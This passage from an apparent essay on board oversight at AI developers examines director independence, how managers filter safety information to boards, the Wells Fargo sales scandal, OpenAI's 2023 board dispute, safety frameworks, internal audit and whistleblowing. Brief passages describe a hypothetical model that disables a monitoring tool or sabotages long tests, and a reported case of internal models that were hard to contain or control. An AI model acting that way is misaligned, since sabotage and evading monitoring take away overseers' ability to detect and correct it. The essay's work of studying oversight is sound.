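Chief executives may also respond to a more independent board by surrounding themselves with allies. Kim and Lu (2016), in *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?*, found that when regulation made boards more independent, chief executives became more closely connected to their top executives, partly by appointing them. This did not happen where the chief executive's social ties to independent directors grew instead. Khanna and colleagues found that executives appointed by the chief executive make fraud harder to detect. A more independent board may therefore depend on more loyal managers for its information.

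Loyal directors can have advantages too. *The bright side of co-opted boards* links co-opted boards to more innovation, apparently because managers who don't fear losing their jobs take more worthwhile risks. An AI developer's chief executive might similarly need the support of loyal directors to hold back a profitable model while investors complain. Such directors may be good for safety if he wants to be more careful than the shareholders do, but not if he is playing down the model's risks.

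This distinction matters because the new structures at AI companies mainly protect directors from investors. Anthropic, for example, created its trust because it thought public benefit status alone did not give directors the right incentives. The trust is a sensible response to pressure for profit, but it protects less against managers who sincerely but wrongly believe their model is safe.

### OpenAI's directors

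Seven of the nine directors on OpenAI's board joined after Altman became chief executive in 2019. That gives the board a co-option share of 78%, compared with an average of 47% in Coles and colleagues' sample. The figure probably overstates Altman's influence. Taylor joined as part of the deal that brought Altman back after the board fired him in November 2023, and Desmond-Hellmann and Seligman were appointed while Altman was off the board.

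Adam D'Angelo is the only outside director on OpenAI's board who joined before Altman became chief executive. He was one of the four directors who fired Altman, and the only one of them to keep his seat. The board said at the time that Altman had not been "consistently candid". *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that an independent review later blamed a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety. D'Angelo's vote fits the finding that directors who joined before the chief executive took office are tougher. But seeing the other three lose their seats may have taught their successors that challenging a popular chief executive is dangerous.

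D'Angelo has been willing to confront management, but he also seems to have a financial interest in OpenAI's growth. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a scorecard by campaigners who oppose the company's restructuring, cites documents from Musk's lawsuit in saying that he personally owns shares in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. Delaying one model would probably not affect a signed contract, but a long pause in building larger models could reduce demand for chips.

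The scorecard also notes that Taylor runs Sierra, which sells AI customer service and is an OpenAI partner. Sierra gives him first-hand experience with AI products, but also a reason to want good models soon. Altman has more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, including some $1.7 billion in the fusion energy company Helion. As chief executive, he doesn't count as an independent director, but the other directors have to judge whether such deals are good for OpenAI. According to the campaigners, a congressional committee is investigating, and ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to scrutinise his dealings before OpenAI goes public. None of this is evidence that a director has ignored a safety problem.

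OpenAI said in March 2024 that it had strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy. Before its 2025 reorganisation, it said that its independent directors held no equity in the company. As a private company, it does not have to publish what they own now. Recusal, in which a director sits out a decision that affects their interests, works well for a single contract but less well for a decision about whether to slow down the whole company, because Taylor can hardly sit that out and still do his job as chair.

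The overlap between OpenAI's two boards is a larger problem. The Foundation can replace the company's directors, but nine of the Foundation's own eleven directors also sit on the company's board. If those nine failed to press management, replacing them would depend on their own votes. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, says of directors who serve on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

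OpenAI has partly addressed this by keeping Kolter off the company's board and making Christiano only an observer there. The campaigners give OpenAI little credit because its agreement with California's attorney general required a second director who served only the Foundation. Christiano was appointed about six weeks before the deadline, though a late appointment can still be a good one. Altman also left the safety committee in September 2024, which is encouraging if independent safety committees work the way independent audit committees do in Khanna and colleagues' results.

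### The directors whom Anthropic's trust elects

Dario Amodei has run Anthropic since he co-founded it in 2021, so every outside director arrived after him. The co-option measure is of little use for a company still run by a founder, because only a fellow founder could have been there first. It is more useful to look at who elected each director. The trust elected Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan and can remove them, so they do not owe their seats to a vote of investors or founders, which is an advantage over most boards.

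The chief executive may still influence them indirectly. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, according to loops, and Anthropic says that they choose new trustees "in consultation with Anthropic". That consultation could be a formality or something close to a veto. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Both could be true, since founders who care about safety will probably choose trustees who share their concerns and trust the founders' judgement.

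A trustee with no stake in the company today can still benefit from it later. Cuéllar went straight from the trust to a senior job at Anthropic. I see no sign that he was lenient with the company as a trustee, and his knowledge of AI policy is a good reason to hire him. But if trustees can expect such offers, they have a reason to stay on good terms with management. A two-year waiting period between serving on the trust and working at the company would remove most of the doubt about their independence.

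Trustees cannot hold a financial stake, but the directors they elect can own stock. Consider a hypothetical director with $3 million of shares who thinks a worrying test result justifies delaying a model. If the delay would cut the share price by 10%, she would lose $300,000. A disaster could cost her the full $3 million, so her shares also give her a reason to be careful, but that reason is too weak because most of the harm would fall on other people. Beasley found less fraud where outside directors owned more stock, which makes sense because fraud usually hurts shareholders in the end. Stock ownership is a less reliable incentive for caution when a risky release might be profitable.

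Yasmin Razavi, the remaining outside director, is a partner at Spark Capital, an investor in Anthropic, and investors originally elected her to represent them. She has a strong reason to look for fraud that would hurt shareholders, but a weaker one to look for problems that would delay revenue. The board's chair, Daniela Amodei, is the company's president and the chief executive's sister, so she fails all four tests. This matters because a chair usually sets the agenda and decides when to end a discussion. An outside chair, or at least a lead outside director who could call meetings without the Amodeis, would make it easier for the other directors to compare their doubts.

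Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan come from different fields and are all fairly new to the board. If they do not yet know one another well, Westphal and Bednar would expect them to keep quiet. Anthropic describes the trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI. The trustees could make that check more convincing by publishing who first proposed each director and by asking each of the three privately what worries them about the next model.

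## Information: what reaches the board

Even directors who are willing to voice doubts need enough information to form them. Most of what they know about a new model comes from the managers they are supposed to check, who have reasons both to inform the board and to withhold information from it.

### Why a chief executive might tell a tough board less

The economists Adams and Ferreira (2005) argue in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2007, that a tougher board may find out less than a friendlier one. Directors need much the same information to advise the chief executive as to monitor him. If he explains the company's situation fully, he gets better advice, but he also shows the directors the alternatives to his own plan, which makes it easier for them to overrule him. Chief executives dislike being overruled, partly because they like being in charge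 and partly because their staff and future employers may think less of them.

In the model, a company has to choose one project. The chief executive knows which set of projects is worth investigating, and often the directors don't. He prefers a somewhat different project from the one that is best for shareholders. If he tells the directors what he knows, they can work out which project is best for shareholders, and they then try to take over the decision. Informed boards try harder to do this than uninformed ones, and more independent boards try harder because their members find it easier to act against him. If he values control enough, he tells the board nothing once its independence passes a certain level.

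Shareholders who understand this have to decide how independent a board they want. If the chief executive doesn't mind interference much, they should choose a fully independent board, because he will share information with it anyway. If he minds more, they may do better with a friendlier board that he is willing to talk to. If he minds a great deal, they may prefer a fully independent board even though he will tell it nothing, because a board friendly enough to win his trust would hardly monitor him at all. But Adams and Ferreira show that shareholders should never accept an uninformed board if the chief executive is nearly always the only one with the information. AI developers may be close to this case, since outside directors have few ways to learn how a model behaved in a test except through the chief executive.

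The trade-off can be reduced to a simple inequality. This is an illustration, not Adams and Ferreira's own equations. Let *a* be the value of the board's advice to the executive, *m* the chance that an informed board intervenes, and *L* his loss if it does. Telling the board pays if

a > mL

Suppose the board's advice is worth 2 to the CEO (a = 2) and he loses 10 if the board intervenes (L = 10). A friendly board intervenes one time in ten (m = 0.1), so he tells it, because his expected loss is only 1. With a tough board that intervenes half the time (m = 0.5), his expected loss rises to 5 and he keeps quiet.

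Now add a separate channel, such as an internal auditor who answers to the board, which exposes a concealed problem with probability *q*. The board is then as likely to intervene as if the executive had told it, and he loses a further *F* for having hidden the problem. Telling gives him a − mL, while concealing gives him −q(mL + F). Telling is better if

a > (1 − q)mL − qF

With F = 10, he tells the tough board once q passes 0.2.

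| Board | Chance of exposure (q) | His payoff from telling | His payoff from concealing | What he does | Chance that the board learns of the problem and intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 0 | 1 | 0 | Tells | 10% |
| Tough | 0 | −3 | 0 | Conceals | 0% |
| Tough | 0.1 | −3 | −1.5 | Conceals | 5% |
| Tough | 0.3 | −3 | −4.5 | Tells | 50% |

Without a separate channel, the friendly board in this example stops more problems than the tough one, because it at least hears about them. That is an argument for friendly boards, but it fails once concealment becomes risky enough. Even a channel that would miss seven out of ten concealed problems (q = 0.3) is enough to stop the executive from concealing any. If the penalty F were only 1, he would go on concealing until q passed 0.5, so a channel achieves much less at a company that punishes concealment lightly.

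The theory is limited because the chief executive in Adams and Ferreira's model either tells the board the truth or tells it nothing. A real chief executive can also downplay a problem, which may get him advice on the easy part with little risk that the board will take over the hard part. Another limit is that the shareholders in the model want to maximize the company's value. A board friendly enough to suit them may be much too friendly for the people a dangerous AI model would harm.

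Adams and Ferreira argue that directors spend so little time at the company that they may not know what they need to be told, so they may be unable to punish a chief executive who tells them too little. This seems right for AI safety. A director can't complain that nobody showed her the results of long tests unless she knows that a model behaves differently in them.

Adams and Ferreira also consider separating advice from monitoring. In Germany and some other countries, a supervisory board monitors a separate management board, so the chief executive can ask for advice without informing the people who might overrule him. They suggest that an American audit committee does something similar. OpenAI's safety committee could too, but OpenAI's two boards overlap so much that when Altman asks the company's directors for advice, most of them also supervise the company from the Foundation.

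### How much directors seem to know

Researchers can't observe what chief executives leave out, so they have tested the theory indirectly. Adams (2009), in *Asking Directors About Their Dual Roles*, surveyed all 1,796 directors and chief executives of listed Swedish companies who lived in Sweden, and received 628 replies. She asked directors whether management had given them sufficient information for a recent strategic decision, and their average agreement was 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 6. Directors who said the chief executive often asked for their advice felt better informed, as the theory predicts. Those who spent more time evaluating management than contributing to strategy felt they took less part in discussions.

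The average of 4.8 is weak reassurance, because directors can't notice the absence of information they don't know exists. The Theranos directors might have given a high score too. It is also unclear whether giving advice leads to better information, since a chief executive may ask for advice mainly from directors he already keeps informed. Still, Adams found that directors who worked in the company's industry generally felt better informed, but that this advantage was smaller for those who concentrated on monitoring. That difference is hard to explain as mere self-satisfaction, so an expert might learn less once management starts to see her as an inspector.

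In *When are outside directors effective?* (2010), Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas looked at company performance instead of directors' opinions. Like Coles and colleagues, they studied companies that new rules had forced to add outside directors. Performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the company and got worse where this was hard. These two effects can cancel out, which may explain why so many earlier studies found that independence made no difference.

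Duchin and colleagues could not directly measure how hard a company was to understand, so in a 2007 draft they used stock analysts as a guide. They treated a company as opaque if few analysts followed it, if the analysts' profit forecasts were far off, or if the analysts disagreed with one another. A typical increase in the share of outside directors (one standard deviation) went with a return on assets 2.2 percentage points lower at opaque companies and 1.6 points higher at transparent ones, although the published estimates may differ.

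Although profits are a poor measure of hidden problems, the result is a warning for AI developers, whose safety records are hard for outsiders to understand even when they have them. Adding independent directors without making those records easier to obtain and interpret may not help, and might do harm if the new directors overrule people who understand the models better.

The most encouraging evidence comes from directors' own investments. *What Do Independent Directors Know?* (Ravina and Sapienza, 2010) examined trades that American executives and directors reported to the SEC between 1986 and 2003. Shares that executives bought beat the market by an average of 12.1% over the next 180 trading days, and shares that independent directors bought at the same companies beat it by about 10%. Audit committee members did better than other independent directors. So independent directors usually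 knew a good deal that the market didn't, and almost as much as the executives, at least when the news was good.

Independent directors also seem to have had some warning of bad news. Their sales beat the market when made shortly before large falls in the share price or around restatements. Some of these directors may have learned of the problem only when the company was preparing to announce it. Or they may have noticed trouble and sold their shares before doing anything about it.

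The gap between executives' and independent directors' returns disappeared at the best-governed companies and was widest at the worst-governed ones, where executives beat the market by 21%. Directors therefore knew least, relative to management, at the companies where shareholders most needed them to be informed. The study also can't separate knowledge from imitation, since a director who sees the finance chief buying shares can buy some too. A director may also be right that profits will rise next quarter without knowing that a safety test has failed.

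### The number that Wells Fargo's board never got

Managers at Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, misled directors with an accurate number. For years, branch employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened accounts that customers had not asked for. Four independent directors later investigated with a law firm, which interviewed 100 people and searched more than 35 million documents. Their *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) is an unusually detailed record of how managers can downplay a problem to a board.

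Management first listed sales abuses as a noteworthy risk in February 2014, after the *Los Angeles Times* reported on them. A year later, management lowered its rating of the risk from high to medium. In April 2015 Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches, told the board's risk committee that 93% of branches had acceptable scores on a new measure of sales quality, and that complaints about sales to the bank's ethics hotline had fallen by 10%. The committee found her presentation superficial and too optimistic.

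The next month Los Angeles sued the bank, and the committee asked for a fuller account. John Stumpf, the chief executive, told the people preparing it to include the number of employees the bank had dismissed for sales abuses. The draft gave a figure of about 1% of branch employees in 2013 and 2014. A lawyer asked what the figure was based on, and during a conference call somebody deleted it. Everyone the investigators interviewed from the call said they could not remember why.

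The investigators concluded from the emails that Claudia Russ Anderson, the branch business's risk officer, had probably argued, with Tolstedt's support, that the figure was unreliable. The head of internal investigations had defended the figure and supplied the totals. Sales abuses had led to 1,229 dismissals and resignations in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014.

At the meeting on 19 May 2015, the committee instead heard that the bank had dismissed 230 people. That figure was correct but covered only one investigation, which had looked for employees with at least 50 improper changes to customers' phone numbers in three months. The 230 were about 9% of the two-year total of 2,522. Directors left the meeting believing that the problem involved 200 to 300 people, mostly in Southern California.

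The committee did much of what a good committee should. Its members distrusted Tolstedt's optimism, asked for the right number and challenged the 50-change threshold, but they still did not get the number. Accurate totals for 2014 and 2015 reached the audit committee in May 2016. The board learned only in September 2016, through the bank's settlements with regulators and Los Angeles, that about 5,300 employees had lost their jobs over sales abuses since 2011. Even a sceptical director can be misled if her question goes through the person with the most reason to understate the answer. The head of internal investigations had the number all along, and a director could have got it by phoning and asking.

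Tolstedt declined to be interviewed, on her lawyer's advice. Wells Fargo's investigators thought she and Russ Anderson had probably kept the figures from the board so they could deal with the problem on their own terms, rather than to encourage misconduct. The desire for that freedom is also the motive in Adams and Ferreira's theory. People who downplay a problem may sincerely intend to fix it, and may think a worried board would only get in the way.

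The downplaying also happened well below the board. An official drafting a report for the audit committee complained in an email that Russ Anderson often challenged his wording, and called this "a classic case of minimizing the negative information". Directors would have seen only the finished version, so they could not have known about the dispute, which might have been more useful to them than anything in the report.

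The directors were investigating a scandal that happened under their own board, so they had an obvious interest in concluding that management had deceived them. They did admit that the board should have insisted on more detailed plans from management and pressed Stumpf harder to replace Tolstedt. But Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, argued that the audit committee had been receiving relevant reports since 2002. The House Committee on Financial Services' *Republican Staff Report* also found "red flags everywhere", starting with an internal investigation in 2004 that identified a rise in sales manipulation.

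The board's papers partly support the critics. References to sales abuses had appeared in the audit committee's materials since at least 2002, but they were scattered through quarterly packages, alongside embezzlement and expense fraud. Each package included one report of 50 to 150 pages, and the page of highlights that introduced the packages from 2013 never mentioned sales abuses. A busy director could easily have missed the references, though nobody had hidden them.

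An AI company's board could miss a number because management left it out of the slides or because it was on page 140 of a system card. The first is harder to excuse, but the second may be more common because it requires no bad intentions. Safety results are also easier to play down than the dismissals at Wells Fargo. Everyone there agreed on what it meant for an employee to lose her job, but two honest engineers can disagree about whether a model that disabled a monitoring tool was sabotaging the test or just trying to finish the task.

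### What OpenAI's board heard in 2022 and 2023

OpenAI's board is the best-documented case at an AI company. Much of the evidence comes from the April and May 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and the company, where former directors and executives testified about what the board knew before it dismissed Altman in November 2023.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Shivon Zilis, then a director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for one of Elon Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she is not a neutral witness. But Helen Toner, another director at the time, had already said in 2024 that the board learned of the launch from Twitter.

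One fairly innocent explanation is that management didn't think the launch of ChatGPT was important enough to mention. OpenAI presented it as a research preview, it was based on a model similar to ones the company already offered, and few people there expected it to become famous. If that is right, the board's problem was that it depended on management to judge what was important.

Keach Hagey reports in *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of Sam Altman, that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India before the safety board it shared with OpenAI had approved it. Neither Altman nor Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, mentioned this during a six-hour meeting with OpenAI's directors. One director found out when an employee stopped her in the corridor on her way out. Hagey also writes that Altman told the directors the safety board had approved three somewhat controversial GPT-4 features. Helen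 Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found that it had approved only one.

A third episode concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. Mira Murati, who was chief technology officer at the time, later testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by the safety board. When asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). Hagey had earlier described the same conversation and identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

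Musk's lawyer made a broader claim, that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that the lawyer asked David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, to assume this was true. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. That is a reasonable view of governance, but it isn't evidence of what Altman did, because Schizer was told to assume the claim was true.

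If Murati's account is right, it also shows how a board can miss information without anyone misleading a director. A technology chief who believes a model doesn't need a review will not order one. Nobody then writes a report that might worry the board, and even a director who reads every page she is sent will find nothing wrong.

By the autumn of 2023 several directors no longer believed what they heard. Tasha McCauley, who voted to dismiss Altman, testified that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Toner described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that she said the decision to dismiss him began when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a fellow director, confided his concerns to her. Sutskever then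 wrote the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying".

Altman rejected this picture. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the jury. Some of his critics had mixed feelings about his dismissal. Sutskever later regretted his part in it and signed a letter calling for Altman's return, because he feared the company would be destroyed. Murati said Altman had at times been deceptive with her, but she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the board for a fuller justification.

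The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Musk had accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman was candid with the board. Several people who had worked closely with Altman testified about his candour, and some of them had no obvious reason to help Musk. Their testimony deserves to be taken seriously, but most of it concerns conversations from years earlier between people who had since fallen out.

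OpenAI's directors learned the most when they did not rely on the chief executive. An employee told one director about India when they happened to meet in a corridor as the director left a meeting. Toner learned about the unapproved features from documents she had asked for, and Sutskever told other directors that executives distrusted Altman. In the earlier example's terms, q was well above zero, but only by luck.

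The case is also consistent with Adams and Ferreira's theory. OpenAI's outside directors were unusually independent and took their safety duties seriously, and they seem to have been told less than they wanted. But the causation could run the other way, since directors who keep discovering things by accident are likely to get tougher.

### What the safety frameworks let directors see

OpenAI and Anthropic now have written rules about what their boards may see. The details below come from the safety frameworks each company had in mid-2025. Both companies revise them, and Anthropic adopted a substantially different version in 2026.

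Under OpenAI's framework, a group of employees called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence about a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides. The Safety and Security Committee can review that decision and demand whatever reports and information it needs from management. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general also lets Kolter attend the company's board meetings and see the safety information its directors receive.

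At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the company had shown that a model was safe enough to proceed with. Before proceeding, they had to send the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust their decision, the report behind it, and any feedback from staff and outside experts. The officer also had to tell the board about serious breaches of the framework. Wells Fargo's directors never saw the argument over the deleted figure. The requirement to pass on staff feedback is especially valuable because it should have let Anthropic's directors see when staff disagreed with a report.

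OpenAI's committee relies mostly on a right to ask for information, while Anthropic's framework required management to send documents without being asked. Wells Fargo's experience suggests that a board needs both arrangements. Its risk committee asked for a number and didn't get it, and its audit committee received relevant papers and didn't notice them. A right to ask only helps directors who know there is something to ask for, while directors who receive documents automatically still have to find the important page and may assume that management has sent them everything.

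Both frameworks also rely on management to give the board its first account of the evidence. Suppose a developer must report to the board when a model gives "significant" help to someone making a biological weapon, and testers find that the model saves a trained chemist two weeks. Managers must then decide whether two weeks is significant, and if they decide it isn't, the directors may never learn that the question came up.

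Such vague wording is common. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, scored 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria it adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its framework used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Most frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development.

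The developers scored poorly on the internal roles that might bring bad news to a board. Seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero, although Anthropic scored 75%. These gaps would be fairly easy to close with existing practices. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 75% on governance, compared with a median of 20%.

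The scores measure what companies have promised in writing, which can differ from what they do. A company might brief its directors thoroughly despite a vague framework, or ignore an excellent one. The scoring also involved judgement, and a standard borrowed from nuclear power may be too demanding for such a young industry. But written promises are especially useful to a director because she can hold management to them. If the framework requires that she receive the testers' feedback, she can ask for it when it is missing. A promise to share information "as appropriate" is harder to enforce, because the chief executive can claim to have kept it whatever he shared.

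### What the boards knew in November 2026

Axios reported in "Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release" (24 November 2026) that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

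No public record appears to show what either company's outside directors had been told by then. They may have known everything in the article and more. The companies' replies suggest that management was taking the problem seriously, and Christiano, who had joined OpenAI's safety committee two months earlier, was unlikely to have avoided the subject. But some directors may have learned from a news website how worried the staff were, much as Wells Fargo's directors learned the number of dismissals from a legal settlement.

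A board that reviews safety evidence mainly before releases may never review a model that employees think is too dangerous to release, because management may not propose releasing it. The company can still use that model internally, perhaps to write the code for its successor. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers' frameworks to cover internal use, but a framework can do this without requiring anyone to brief the board each time a model becomes more capable.

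The article was also about how many of the people who work with a model trust it, which safety reports rarely cover. Employees can be wrong, and those who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. Still, directors should want to know if half of the safety team would refuse to release a model that management describes as under control. They could find out within a day through an anonymous survey asking everyone on the team whether they would release the model and what the board has not been told.

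## Reporting lines: how warnings can bypass management

Directors can learn from a survey what a safety team thinks at one point in time, but an employee who finds something alarming between surveys needs to be able to tell someone who doesn't work for the managers responsible for it.

### Two bosses

A reporting line determines whom an employee or unit answers to, and who can appoint, pay and dismiss them. Most employees have one boss, but units that check other people's work often have two. An internal audit unit usually answers to the board on the substance of its work, so directors approve its annual plan, read its findings and can request investigations. It answers to management on administrative matters such as office space, holidays and expenses.

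When a unit reports to both the chief executive and the board, and the two disagree, it will tend to side with whichever controls its head's job and salary. If the chief executive sets the chief auditor's bonus and can dismiss her, her right to address the board is worth little, because he could dismiss her the first time she used it against him.

At Wells Fargo, the risk officer Claudia Russ Anderson reported to Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches whose risks Russ Anderson was supposed to check. Russ Anderson had only a secondary "dotted line" to the bank's chief risk officer. She probably argued for removing the number of dismissals from the board's papers.

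Paul Moore, head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, warned that the bank's sales culture was dangerous. The chief executive dismissed him in 2004, and a sales manager with no background in risk took over the job. An accounting firm hired by the bank sided with management, so Moore's account is disputed. But by the time HBOS needed a rescue in 2008, its directors had lost the person most inclined to tell them what could go wrong.

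### One warning, two routes

The table traces a hypothetical warning based on the earlier example, in which a model sabotaged its work in 12 of 40 long tests and 2 of 960 short ones.

| Step | Through management only | With a separate line to the board |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher finds the problem | She writes "12 of 40 long tests" in a report to her team leader | She sends the same report to internal audit, which records the date |
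| The team leader reads it | He calls the result preliminary and asks for more tests | An auditor asks for the original test records |
| The head of safety prepares a summary | She combines all the tests and writes "1.4%" | The auditor compares the summary with the records |
| The vice-president plans the launch | He writes "known issue, fix under way" | The auditor asks who is working on the fix and when it is due |
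| The chief executive briefs the board | He mentions the issue in one line, or leaves it out | The safety committee gets his briefing and a one-page note about the long tests |

Nobody in the middle column has to lie, and a busy manager might defend each change, but the changes add up. If each of the four managers has an 80% chance of passing on the warning intact, it reaches the board intact only 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

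Now suppose the researcher has a 50% chance of using the separate line, and the auditor passes on 90% of the warnings he receives. The separate line then delivers the warning 45% of the time. If the two routes fail independently, the board hears the warning through at least one of them 68% of the time. But if staff are afraid and only 10% would use the separate line, that figure falls to 46%, hardly better than with no separate line.

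A separate reporting line can also change what the board hears through management, because a chief executive who could be caught withholding a warning has more reason to report it himself, as in the earlier example of a tough board.

### Internal audit

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues that AI companies should copy an arrangement most listed companies already have. The people who build and sell the product manage its risks. Specialists, such as a safety team, help and challenge them. Internal auditors stay out of this work and tell the board whether the others are doing it properly. For example, a chief risk officer might tell directors how dangerous a model is, and the chief auditor would tell them how reliable that assessment is.

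Schuett suggests several jobs for the auditors. They could ask how the company decided which tests to run, since nobody learns anything from a test that was left out. They could sit in on discussions of results, because the people who evaluate a model during training are often the ones who built it and may play down bad results without realising it. They could also interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company follows its safety framework.

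Employees could also take their worries to the auditors. Auditors are more independent than a line manager but still work for the company, so a researcher could show them a result that would be dangerous to publish, such as a method for making a weapon.

Schuett concedes three limits. First, audits cause friction and delay. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks auditors might have found flaws that added weeks or months. Second, senior managers can capture auditors through informal influence, even when the auditors are formally independent. Third, the benefits depend on who does the audits, and few people understand both auditing and frontier AI. There are also no established methods yet for combining the two.

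Capture and a shortage of skill seem more serious than delay, which can help when a model is dangerous. Wells Fargo's internal auditors generally concluded that the bank's controls on sales abuses were working. An auditor who checks that a safety test took place but can't judge its quality could give directors the same false comfort. Schuett also admits it is hard to say whether internal audit would have changed anything in OpenAI's 2023 crisis.

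Still, the case for trying internal audit is strong. Internal auditors found far more of the frauds in the ACFE's survey than external auditors did, and most of the AI developers that Stelling and colleagues examined scored zero for having an internal audit function. Going public may help, because the New York Stock Exchange requires companies to have one within a year of listing. But a newly listed company will probably hire accountants to check its financial controls, so directors would have to ask for people who can check safety tests.

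### Risk officers at banks

A chief risk officer is a senior manager whose job is to measure and limit risk across the company. The best evidence on these officers comes from banks, because many had one before the 2007–2008 financial crisis.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, studied 372 American banks and collected details about risk officers by hand for a smaller group. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns and return on equity during the crisis than those where the officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. The usual measures of good governance, such as the proportion of independent directors, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse performance. However, few banks had a risk officer who reported directly to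 the board, and those that did may have been more careful in other ways.

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2010), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli looked at how powerful the risk officer was at the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies. They scored each company on whether it had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The score also reflected how often the board's risk committee met and whether its members had banking experience.

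A one-standard-deviation increase in a bank's score went with a fall of 0.62 standard deviations in its tail risk the next year. Tail risk was the average loss on the bank's shares during the stock market's worst 5% of days. The study compared each bank with itself in other years, so permanent differences between banks cannot explain the result. Banks with high scores in 2006 also held fewer of the risky mortgage securities that later did so much damage. In the version published in 2013, Ellul and Yerramilli extended the data to 1995–2010 and found that banks with stronger risk management had lower tail risk and higher profits relative to their assets.

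A bank that becomes more cautious might both take fewer risks and pay its risk officer better. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this out with a statistical method that uses each bank's earlier history. The result held, but the method cannot fully replace an experiment.

American rules now require the chief risk officer of a large bank to report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. *Causal impact of risk oversight function on bank risk* points out that such a rule might achieve nothing, because banks could treat it as a nuisance and comply only formally. This fits Ellul and Yerramilli's focus on pay and rank. At an AI developer, giving the head of safety a direct line to the board would matter less than paying her comparably to the head of product.

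The bank studies measured losses to shareholders, not whether risk officers told directors about hidden problems. A risk officer may reduce risk by stopping a trade herself, without the board hearing of it. The studies are therefore better evidence for giving a head of safety real power than for expecting her to reliably inform the board.

### Reports from staff

Tips expose more fraud than any other method, so a board should want employees to speak up. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) examines more than 1.2 million reports that employees of American listed companies made through hotlines and similar systems run by one large provider.

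A large number of reports doesn't necessarily mean that a company is badly run. Stubben and Welch found that a typical increase in reports (one standard deviation) was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over the next three years. This is probably because employees report more when they trust the system, and the company can then fix problems before anyone sues. Another possible explanation is that better-managed companies have both more trusting employees and fewer lawsuits.

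In related work, the same researchers found that managers were 47.7% more likely to substantiate second-hand reports than first-hand ones. This is a reason to take an engineer's warning seriously at an AI company, even if the engineer only heard about a failed test from a colleague and has no documents to prove it.

Most hotline reports concern harassment, theft or expenses, where it is fairly clear what counts as misconduct. A researcher who believes that a test of deception was too easy may not think to report this to a hotline, and the person who answers may not understand the concern, so the recipient of safety reports should know something about AI.

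### What the law expects of directors

Many American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts recognise a duty of oversight, known as the Caremark duty after a 1996 case. Directors must make a good-faith effort to have a reporting system, and they must not consciously ignore the warnings it produces. Shareholders seldom win suits for breach of this duty, because they have to show bad faith and not just carelessness.

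*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty more demanding. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. A shareholder sued the directors. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because, according to the complaint, the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had passed some favourable information to the board but left out reports that gave a very different picture.

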